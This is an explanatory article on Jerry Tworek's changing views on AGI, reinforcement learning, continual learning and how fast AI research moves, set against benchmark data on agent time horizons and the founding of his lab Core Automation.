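# Jerry Tworek on AGI timelines and the pace of AI progress

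## Who is Jerry Tworek, and what did he expect from reinforcement learning?

Jerry Tworek is a Polish AI researcher who led the work on o1 and o3, the first reasoning models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and now runs his own AI lab, Core Automation. He has spoken repeatedly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. His views are unusual because he helped build a training method that, by his own account, he once expected to lead straight to AGI, and he has since concluded that AGI needs more.

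Tworek studied mathematics at the University of Warsaw and planned to make a career of it. According to Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, he found academic life too rigid and went into trading instead, first as an intern in equity derivatives at JPMorgan Chase and then at a hedge fund he co-founded. DQN, a program from the Google lab DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games, drew him to AI. He had seen no real intelligence in classifiers, the neural networks that sort inputs into categories, but a program that learned complicated behaviour by playing seemed different to him.

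Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with him. His first project there was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The team trained the network that controlled the hand in simulation and then moved it to a physical hand, and on *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* he credits himself with one of the core breakthroughs. He then turned to code. He writes that he carried out every stage of the research behind the model that powered GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant launched in 2021, and trained it himself. He was also a main contributor to Codex, OpenAI's first family of code models, and his team's work on programming went into ChatGPT and GPT-4. Next came o1 (September 2024), o3 (April 2025), and then two agents built on o3, which are models that act through tools over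 many steps. One writes software, and the other operates a computer and a web browser.

OpenAI's credits for o1 list seven people under "Leadership" and mark only Tworek as "overall". His job title is less clear. Panda (2026) writes in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* that he became vice president of research in 2022. But reporters called him OpenAI's research lead in September 2024, and he still described himself that way on a homepage that mentions GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

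On 5 January 2026, Tworek announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He told his team in a message that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In an interview recorded a few days later for Core Memory, journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, he said that high-risk, pioneering work had become difficult as the company grew more conservative.

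### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Tworek's forecasts depend on two kinds of training. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Given the words "The capital of Poland is", it should assign a high probability to "Warsaw". When it doesn't, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve the prediction. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network has learned a broad range of facts and concepts.

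In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries something and receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kowalski, Tworek compares this to training a dog, where good behaviour earns a treat or a smile and bad behaviour earns a show of displeasure. The model's policy is the function that turns what it observes into what it does. Its environment is everything that it perceives and that changes in response to its actions. A guitar is an environment for someone learning to play it, because each pluck of a string produces a sound to learn from.

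RL can also train a model to reason. Suppose a model is told that a mother is three times as old as her daughter and in twelve years will be twice as old, and is asked the daughter's age. If it answers at once, it may just produce a plausible number. Suppose instead that it tries the puzzle a hundred times, writing out its working, and gets the right answer, twelve, in twenty of them. Training then strengthens the habits that those twenty attempts share. One might be to write the daughter's age as *d*, set up the equation 3*d* + 12 = 2(*d* + 12), solve it, and check that 48 is twice 24. A reasoning model is one that has been trained this way on a great many problems and now works through new ones at length before it answers. Tangermann's *OpenAI Just Released Its Long-Awaited “Strawberry” Model* describes a demonstration in which o1 took thirty seconds over a puzzle about the ages of a prince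 and a princess.

OpenAI never published its full training method for o1, but in the company's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of its researchers explained that RL had led the model to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, infers from OpenAI's announcement that the company began with an ordinary pretrained model, and that the novelty lay mainly in the data and the training process, with little change to the architecture. When Tworek talks about scaling RL, he likewise means doing much more of it on top of a pretrained model, rather than doing without pretraining.

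### How reliable the record is

Tworek has made most of his statements about AGI on podcasts, and the recordings are the best evidence of what he said. His own writing is the next best source, though he has written less on the subject. His homepage, which also survives as a copy at another address, is mostly a list of projects. He posts on X as @MillionInt. The press has picked up his farewell message there, and Kowalski has picked up a post in which Tworek recommends one of his own interviews to anyone curious about RL. Neither post discusses when or how AGI might come.

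Direct quotations in established outlets are solid evidence of Tworek's wording. Futurism and PC Gamer both quoted his 2024 remarks on o1, but both took them from the same interview with The Verge, so they count as one source.

Machine-made summaries of podcasts need more care. The website Stellar Moments has published two, one for each of the long interviews Tworek gave in January 2026. The summary of the second, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), matches The Decoder's news report on the same conversation, *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, fairly well. Both quote him as saying "Intelligence always finds a way" and include a version of his remark that things get hopeless quickly once a model fails. The summary of the first, *Jerry Tworek* (2026), makes at least one glaring error, crediting Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former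 chief scientist, with the view that the age of research is ending. In November 2025, Sutskever had said nearly the opposite, that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Kowalski's article, the fullest written account of Tworek's October 2025 interview, misspells the host's name and mixes its own commentary into Tworek's answers. Pages like these give a fair idea of what was discussed but are a poor source for exact quotations.

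### What he said about o1 in 2024

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and Tworek was one of the people who explained it to reporters. Tangermann reported that Tworek told The Verge the model was trained with "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset tailored to it. Tworek also said, “We have noticed that this model hallucinates less,” meaning that it states falsehoods as fact less often, but he added that “we can’t say we solved hallucinations.”

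The results at launch were similarly uneven. According to PC Gamer's *Look out, OpenAI's latest chatbot hallucinates less*, o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, scored 13%. It could also count the three r's in "strawberry", which GPT-4o sometimes failed to do. But it had less factual knowledge than GPT-4o, couldn't browse the web or process images, answered more slowly, and cost developers three to four times as much to use.

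Tworek's remarks to The Verge, as the press relayed them, did not mention AGI, but others at OpenAI were readier to discuss it. Bob McGrew, then the chief research officer, called reasoning "the critical breakthrough" on the way to human-like intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said no when asked whether o1 amounted to AGI. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the introduction to a podcast with three of Tworek's colleagues, called combining language models with the kind of RL behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a "holy grail" for many leading labs.

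### The October 2025 interview

A year later Tworek gave his first podcast interview, an hour with the investor Matt Turck. According to Kowalski, he described o1 as good mainly at puzzles and closer to a technical demonstration than a useful product. The first reasoning model he fully trusted was o3, which could use tools, draw on information from several sources and keep searching for an answer.

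Other evidence supports this account. When o1 was released, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1* called the model "a prototype" and found it far from a coherent product. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* advertised the models' full access to the tools within ChatGPT, the ability Tworek singled out. According to Stellar Moments, he gave the same account again in January 2026, adding that OpenAI had committed to reasoning models before they had a market.

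He saw GPT-5 as a further round of the same approach and suggested that one could think of it as "o3.1". That label comes from a summary and may not be his exact wording, but he writes on his homepage that GPT-5's reasoning model is "heavily based on o3". In his view, the big step of 2025 was o3 in April, and the more famous release of GPT-5 in August extended it. He told Turck that OpenAI's next aim was another jump of the same size as o3.

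Tworek held that pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) depend on each other, and that RL alone could not lead to AGI. He gave the example of GPT-4, which disappointed OpenAI's staff soon after its initial training because its longer answers lost coherence. OpenAI fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. He argued that RL could in principle work in any field where someone can evaluate the result and compute a signal from it, even if answers are not simply right or wrong. But he said RL has more bottlenecks and more ways to fail than pretraining, and he compared RL to making semiconductors and pretraining to making steel.

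Tworek also said that AGI would require both pretraining and RL, along with other elements. He expected that these would be added to the existing design without replacing it. He would not guess when models might improve themselves without much human help, but he was confident that OpenAI was on the right track.

### The belief he says he gave up

According to Stellar Moments' summary of the January 2026 Core Memory interview, Tworek said that about a year and a half earlier he had been certain that scaling RL as far as it would go would produce AGI. That points to mid-2024, shortly before o1 came out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, a report on the same interview, confirms that he had thought scaling RL would lead directly to AGI and now saw further requirements, though it does not confirm the date. The main requirement was continual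 learning, a model's ability to keep learning while it is in use.

His earlier belief is understandable. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks earlier RL systems for games failed to generalise because they began with no knowledge of the world and learned little more than reflexes. Pretraining supplies the missing knowledge, and RL can then build skills on it. If RL improves any skill that can be scored, and a great many can, then more RL seems like a way to reach general ability. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that enough separately trained skills add up to competence on unfamiliar problems. He explains his change of view by saying that some obstacles become apparent only once a system has overcome earlier ones.

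None of Tworek's reported statements from 2024 confirms his recollection. His remarks to The Verge are about how OpenAI trained o1 and how often the model made things up. They are consistent with great confidence in the method's future but don't express it. McGrew's phrase "critical breakthrough" shows that there were high hopes among OpenAI's leaders, but it is not a claim that RL would be enough. The evidence that Tworek held this belief is therefore his own memory, and he may remember the belief as tidier than it was. Still, he had little to gain by inventing it, since it means admitting that he misjudged his own work.

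The October 2025 interview is better evidence because it dates from before Tworek left OpenAI. In it, he expected AGI to need elements beyond pretraining and RL. If Kowalski reports this correctly, Tworek had dropped the idea that scaling RL would be enough about three months before he resigned. His rejection of "pure RL" doesn't show this, because the earlier belief presumably took pretraining for granted. In January he went further, telling Core Memory that entirely new architectures interested him more than further improvements to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Some of the difference between the two interviews could be a change in what he felt free to say, since in October he was a senior OpenAI researcher speaking in public about the company's plans and may have had private doubts.

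## What does he say current models lack?

Tworek's main answer is continual learning. He argued this in both of his January 2026 interviews, most fully in the second, on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. He also wants multimodal perception, the ability to take in images, sound and video as well as text, but he has said much less about it.

### The argument for continual learning

According to Stellar Moments' summary, Tworek sees basically no limit to how far pretraining or RL can improve whatever it targets. A lab that wants a model to be good at a skill can do RL on that skill and expect to succeed.

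Tworek suspects that current models do not generalise very well to tasks unlike those in their training. Perhaps RL is still young and more of it will bring broader competence, but he leans towards thinking that the field needs something new. Labs work around the problem by finding out what the last model did badly, collecting data aimed at those weaknesses and training the next model on it. Tworek considers this powerful but slow, and he would like a method that gets more out of less data.

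Tworek also said "there isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" after a failure, according to The Decoder. A user can paste in the error message, rephrase the request or offer encouragement, but none of this changes the weights. People learn as they work, not in a separate mode, he pointed out in the Core Memory interview that The Decoder also covered. He now thinks AGI requires continual learning, and he would not call a model AGI unless it could "get unstuck on solving a problem". He accepts that this is partly a matter of definition, since other people might apply the term to a model that solves olympiad problems and proves new theorems.

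The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a model with fixed weights will stay stuck. A model's next action depends on both its weights and its context (the text it is given), and every new error message changes that context. A model with fixed weights can therefore behave differently after a failure, though it is harder to say whether the difference is enough to get it unstuck.

### One bug, three responses

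Suppose a company's billing program occasionally charges a customer twice, and a coding agent has to fix it. The cause is a message queue the company wrote itself, which delivers some messages twice when one server's clock runs slow. The agent's training included thousands of double-charging bugs but nothing like this queue.

The agent could retry from scratch, but each attempt would start from the same weights and description, so its guesses would come from the same distribution. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including one that works, though the agent would need a test to identify it. If the agent never considers the clock, each attempt has no chance of success, and retrying won't help.

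Tasks that a model almost always fails seem to be common. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, gives an example from GPT-5 on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a skilled person between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six failures don't prove that a seventh attempt would fail, but they do suggest that repetition alone has limits.

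Keeping notes works better. The agent writes down that adding a lock changed nothing, that all the duplicates came from one server, and that this server's clock is forty seconds slow. The next attempt starts with those facts in its context, so the agent is much more likely to guess correctly and get unstuck without any change to its weights.

The problem arises later in a long job, when code and logs fill the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. The agent must then summarise or discard material, and it may drop the detail about the clock before it has any reason to think the clock matters. Saving notes in files gets round the limit only if the agent knows which file to open, which is harder when there are ten thousand of them. Some skills may also be hard to write down. For example, a person can read a whole book about the guitar and still be unable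 to play.

The remaining option is to update the weights. Training on the episode could make the model more inclined to suspect clocks whenever messages arrive twice, in any company's software, without looking up a note. This is closest to what Tworek wants. But ordinary RL strengthens whatever the successful attempts have in common, so it has nothing to strengthen if a hundred attempts have all failed in the same way. Somebody has to solve the bug another way first, or find signs of partial progress in the failed attempts.

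Start-ups are already working on where to put this kind of knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of the company Trajectory discusses what to train into a model and what to leave to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its work. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, favor training the knowledge into the model's weights. They want a model to know a company as well as an employee of several years does. They have a product to sell, but an experienced employee is a good standard for a model, and notes alone may not be enough to meet it.

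### Why continual learning is hard

Tworek blames training, which he calls a "fundamentally fragile process". According to Stellar Moments, he says researchers must work hard to keep a training run on course, or it breaks down and yields no usable model. People absorb surprising news all the time and hardly ever start talking gibberish, but models fairly often do. In a lab, engineers can watch a run and return to an earlier copy when something goes wrong. A model that learned constantly from its users would need a training process that stayed stable without that supervision.

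Even a stable process can destroy old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how. The network multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With both weights set to 1, it has already learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, only *a* affects the error, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* alone. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 4 instead of 2.

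The network could have fit both facts, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 satisfy them. Training missed that solution because the new example carried no information about the old one. Training on both examples together would have found it, and labs can protect a large model's existing abilities in much the same way, by mixing old material with new. This is practical in an occasional large training run but far less practical after every bug, because labs would have to retrain the model on a sample of everything it had learned and check which abilities the update had damaged.

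Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He thinks the cure lies in the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed. It resets a small share of a network's least-used units during training, so that the network always has fresh capacity. But the algorithm was originally meant to keep networks able to learn new things, which is different from retaining what they have already learned. Sutton still has to show that the cure works in a model as large as a leading language model.

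Sutton also has a different reason for wanting continual learning. His "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that needs constant updating. Tworek's argument concerns problems a model can't solve, but Sutton's would apply even to a model that never got stuck, because its knowledge would still go out of date or miss local detail. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Like Tworek, he now has a business stake in the question, having founded Oak Lab with his former student Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience.

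Some narrower systems can already adjust after training. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by doctoral student Ying Wang and colleagues on a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. Their method lets the model adjust during planning when, say, an object weighs less than expected. But language models often lack the almost immediate feedback that a robot gets on its predictions.

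### Feedback and perception

Tworek thinks the limits of RL depend on feedback rather than subject. Programming and competition mathematics give quick, clear results. A writer may wait years to see how the market receives a book, and a founder may need five to ten years to learn whether a company's early decisions were good or just lucky. He doesn't think such work is permanently out of reach. He gives the example of an expert surgeon who relies on experience to go against established practice and succeeds. He believes models could eventually do the same, but wonders how long it would take with today's architectures.

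This is also a problem for his own proposal, because continual learning would let a model use feedback as soon as it arrived but wouldn't make the feedback arrive sooner. A novelist relies on her own judgement to cut a bad chapter before she has any sales figures, and a model that learned on the job would need a similar ability to judge unfinished work.

METR tested this kind of judgement in the latest update to its measurements, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's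 Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this type, so nobody can say much about how fast models are improving at them.

Tworek's interest in video games may explain why he also asks for multimodal perception. According to Stellar Moments, he wants to use games for training because an agent in a game has to act, see what happens and adapt, while a model that only predicts text never has to deal with the consequences of a wrong prediction. An agent that can't see the screen would learn little this way. Perception looks like the easier of his two requirements. o1 could not process images when it came out, but within a year OpenAI had an agent built on o3 that could operate a computer.

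### How long can models work alone?

In October 2025, Tworek told Turck that models could work on their own for 30 minutes, an hour or longer. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is based on how long tasks take a skilled person rather than how long an agent runs. It is the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might run for well under an hour.

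Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, and METR later put GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week would be more than seventeen times GPT-5's horizon, but the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old set, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

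Equal multiples on this scale aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30. If the pattern holds for longer tasks, the recent gains are more impressive than the earlier ones.

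Results from everyday work are much worse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI's agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks unaided, at a time when METR's chart showed the best models succeeding half the time on a week's work.

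The gap is wider still when models must succeed 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At that success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it sets for employees.

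Part of the explanation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on earlier conversations, unstated aims and familiarity with a particular codebase. METR compares its time horizons to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, and warns that they don't describe someone who already knows the project. This is good evidence for Tworek's view, because continual learning would give models that knowledge.

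It isn't conclusive. An agent may need help because its instructions were vague, and more learning wouldn't always fix that. Slow feedback can't explain the whole pattern either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Engineers can test and time inference code, so it should suit RL fairly well.

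### Can a static model get unstuck?

Taken literally, Tworek's claim is too strong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Models with fixed weights now complete many tasks that would take a person hours or days. Tworek's own work also counts against the claim, since RL taught o1 to correct its errors as it reasoned. In his support, The Decoder cites a study by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models can collapse on problems outside their training patterns, but that study is too old to tell us much about the models of late 2026.

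A more recent case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete proof that a computer can check step by step, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The company published the proof in September 2026.

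On a job of that size, many first attempts must have failed. The agents presumably kept the same weights throughout, as is normal, but they had good substitutes for learning. A proof checker rejects bad steps at once, and many agents could try different things in parallel. Every result that passed the check could go into a shared store, where other agents could use it without knowing its proof. This store would serve as the project's memory, and it would be more trustworthy than a note about the billing bug because its theorems had been checked. The agents also had a known proof to follow. The project suggests that notes, tools and retries may be able to replace learning in the weights even on a very large job, at least where checking is immediate and the route is known.

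Bob McGrew, the former OpenAI research chief, believes the main ingredients of AGI already exist. If he is right, better notes, longer context windows and regular retraining should gradually close the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's success rates rose between March and October without any announced breakthrough in continual learning, which fits his view. Tworek could reply that this is the slow loop he described, in which a lab finds the weaknesses and trains a better model. The agent that spent a week on the billing program would still have only its own notes about the program's strange clock.

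## What does he think sets the pace of progress?

Tworek also attributes the steady improvement of AI models to the slow loop of finding a model's weaknesses and training a better one, and to the extra computing power that each new model gets. No round of the loop needs a new idea. If a lab tracks two hundred skills and improves twenty of them with each model, the average score rises smoothly, even though most skills barely change in any one round. Tworek thinks progress could be faster, but nearly every lab follows this procedure and hardly anyone is looking for a better one.

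### Why the labs resemble one another

In the January 2026 Core Memory interview, Tworek complained that the major labs were all refining the same transformer technology and selling nearly identical products. According to The Decoder, he thinks that most users can't tell the best models apart and that researchers who want to work outside the mainstream struggle to find a place to do it. Stellar Moments reports that he described the problem in terms of RL, where a learner must divide its effort between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better. For example, a program that keeps using the first decent route it finds through a maze will miss any shorter one. Tworek thinks the industry now puts almost all its effort into exploiting what already works.

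He blames competition first. Labs must always look strong to keep their users and justify what they spend on chips, which makes it hard to defend a project that may produce nothing for two years. Lab structure is another obstacle, because each team has its own area and an idea that spans several teams belongs to none of them. Tworek also argues that high pay, which he calls "pretty crazy these days", makes researchers less willing to take risks. They have more to lose from a bad year, so they look for quick successes.

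Some of his own examples don't fit this critique well. He praised Anthropic for building remarkable coding models with less computing power and a smaller team than its rivals, yet Anthropic follows the same basic recipe. Focus and good execution evidently make a large difference among labs that use it.

The history of o1 also complicates his argument, because a big lab did support that risky project. 许 gives Tworek's account of it in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, along with a Chinese transcript of an August 2026 interview. In early 2019, Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's staff that the company should train a huge generative model on all the data it could get and then apply RL. Tworek wanted to try this on GPT-3 as soon as its training began, and the first Codex was one such experiment. For a long time the gains were small. Then an experiment showed early promise, and Jakub Pachocki,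 now OpenAI's chief scientist, offered Tworek chips to see how far it would scale. OpenAI did back an unproven idea, but it committed large resources only after that result.

### Replacing the transformer

Tworek says the transformer has become the bottleneck. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. It therefore does roughly as much work on a routine "the" as on a key digit in the answer to a difficult sum. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek would prefer a design that uses more computation where the problem is harder. Reasoning models already partly get around this limit by writing more tokens on harder problems, but each token still goes through the same number of layers.

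Tworek recalls only three or four serious attempts to replace the transformer during his seven years at OpenAI. In August, he described several points at which such an attempt can fail. The researcher must first write code for an unfamiliar design, which used to be very difficult. If a small version works, managers must approve far more chips for a larger one, but the researcher needs those chips to get the results that would justify them. Scaling up may then occupy dozens of people for months. Meanwhile, other teams keep improving the transformer, and the new design may fail to catch up.

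In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach checked the top ten models on every major benchmark and found only transformers. They could dominate because the transformer is the best architecture or because its rivals never got enough computing power to compete. The only way to find out is to train a rival on a comparable scale.

Labs do make large changes within the transformer. Dubach reports that over 60% of the leading models released in 2025 used mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Dubach thinks mixture of experts may be the biggest practical advance since the original transformer. If so, the labs have explored more than Tworek's complaint suggests, though they have stayed close to a design they already trusted.

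Tworek also calls it a losing game for a new company to hire researchers and train transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up can't match their computing power, so this is sound business advice even if the transformer is the best possible design, and it isn't evidence that a better architecture exists.

### Core Automation

Tworek launched Core Automation in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research. It is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, and on architectures that should gain more from scale than transformers do. According to 许, its guiding aim is a model that keeps learning from its users, the ability Tworek thinks AGI most needs.

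Tworek places the company in a third generation of AI labs, though he admits he is simplifying. DeepMind and OpenAI started before anyone knew that large-scale AI would work, and did research to find out. After GPT-3 showed that more computing power produced better models, Anthropic and others set out to scale up. The newest labs can use AI agents to do AI research from the start. Tworek thinks of a lab as a process that turns computing power into insights, and he wants to run as many experiments as possible in a given time.

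Agents could remove the first obstacle on his list. If an agent can write the code for a strange new architecture in an afternoon, one researcher can test an idea that once needed a team. The later obstacles remain, because a large test still takes many chips, and a start-up has to raise the money for them.

Tworek's company, Core Automation, has been raising a lot of money. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts its first round at $100 million, at a valuation of $1 billion, and describes early talks in May 2026 about raising another $300–500 million at about $4 billion. Axios, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported on 13 August that the company was seeking up to $500 million. Tworek therefore has a strong financial interest in the view that transformers hold progress back and agents can speed up the search for a replacement. He was already criticising the labs in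 January, before he had a company to promote, but he made his most striking claims about speed in August, while the company was looking for investors.

### From a month to a day

Tworek said that it was possible to cut the length of an experiment from a month to a day, which would be a 30-fold speed-up. People at Core Automation still supply most of the insights and choose the direction, while agents make the work as easy as possible to carry out.

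The speed-up for a whole project would be much smaller. Suppose a project takes 30 days of execution and 10 days (an assumed figure) of human thinking. If agents cut the 30 days to one, the project takes 11 days instead of 40, about 3.6 times faster. Even instant execution would make it only 4 times faster. To speed up the whole project 30-fold, the lab would also have to cut the thinking from 10 days to about 8 hours.

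Making experiments easier to run might reduce the thinking time, because a researcher who would once have spent a week deciding which of five ideas to try could try all five. But in January, according to Stellar Moments, Tworek recommended running fewer experiments and thinking harder about each one. He may have changed his mind as agents improved, or he may want both, with agents running the experiments so that people have more time to think, in which case human thinking would set the pace.

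The 30-fold figure also depends on agents carrying out the work reliably. Tworek says they are very good at following fairly clear instructions, but in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Each time an agent fails, people have to spend more time on the project.

### A kernel 60 times faster

Tworek also said in August that an agent had made a QR decomposition kernel 60 times faster in four weeks, for about $100,000. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and QR decomposition splits a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, into two simpler matrices. An AI lab might want a fast version because some methods for training language models split matrices in similar ways.

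In June 2026, Core Automation and the programming community GPU Mode ran a public contest to speed up this same calculation. In *Auto-research with codex*, the entrant sankalp explains the problem and describes coming 12th out of 183 with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. The standard method works through a matrix column by column, using reflections to turn the unwanted numbers into zeros. For example, the column (12, 6, −4) has length 14, and a reflection can send it to (−14, 0, 0). Each reflection also changes the columns to its right, so the program can't start on the next column until it has finished the current one. The parts of the chip built for fast matrix multiplication sit idle in the meantime. The solution is to work through a strip of 32 or 64 columns in order, then apply all its reflections to the rest of the matrix at once, using three large multiplications.

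With this method and many smaller improvements, sankalp cut the average time from about 419 milliseconds to 1.8 in 14 days. The final version is 232 times faster than a general-purpose library routine, but only 60 times faster than the first version in sankalp's tracked history, which took 108.8 milliseconds. The match with Tworek's figure may be a coincidence, but the difference between the two multiples shows how much the speed-up depends on the starting point. The software company Cursor ran a team of agents on 235 kernel problems for three weeks and reported an average speed-up of 38%.

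The contest makes Tworek's claim believable, since an amateur with $220 worth of AI subscriptions achieved a larger speedup in half the time, although the organisers allowed practically unlimited test runs. AI research as a whole may still speed up far less. If QR decomposition takes 5% of a training run, making it 60 times faster shortens the run by just under 5%. The larger benefit might come from training methods that were previously too slow to consider.

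### How good are the agents' ideas?

Tworek said in August that agents' research ideas were usually poor. They could be creative, but no model understood the subject as deeply as a person who had worked on AI for ten years.

The contest supports him. Below about 3 milliseconds, the agent got stuck adjusting settings and trying small variants of the same idea, so sankalp supplied ideas, asked a second model for advice, and told the agent to keep three to five promising versions instead of only the fastest. Keeping several versions helped because a new approach often starts out slower than a well-tuned old one, and an agent that keeps only the fastest version will discard it. New architectures face the same difficulty when competing with the transformer. Bhakta (2026), in *Autoresearch for Kernels*, also found agents good at testing many settings and bad at coming up with ideas.

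The best evidence against Tworek came two months later from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home". With *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, and the best earlier methods needed about 1.3ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time must grow like *c*ⁿ for some *c* greater than 1. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted this hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its faster algorithm with no human input.

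An AI can therefore have a deep and original idea on a problem that experts had studied for decades. Tworek was describing the usual quality of agents' ideas, so one brilliant idea doesn't prove him wrong, though it would have by October if he had meant that agents couldn't have one at all. The question was also already famous, so the model didn't have to work out what was worth asking, which is much of the skill in AI research.

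Bad ideas can also be ruled out faster in mathematics, so an agent that rarely has good ones could be extremely useful to a mathematician but nearly useless to an AI lab. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good. If a computer can check each proposed proof in a minute, it will get through all thousand in about 17 hours. If each idea is instead a new way of training a model and needs a day on a cluster of chips, testing them one after another takes nearly three years.

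### Checking the results

According to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, Tworek said in a July 2026 talk that he expects checking to become the bottleneck as agents produce more ideas and experiments than people can inspect. He also said that "the era of evals is done", by which he seems to mean that people can no longer learn enough from fixed tests. He would rather see whether a system keeps improving in real use.

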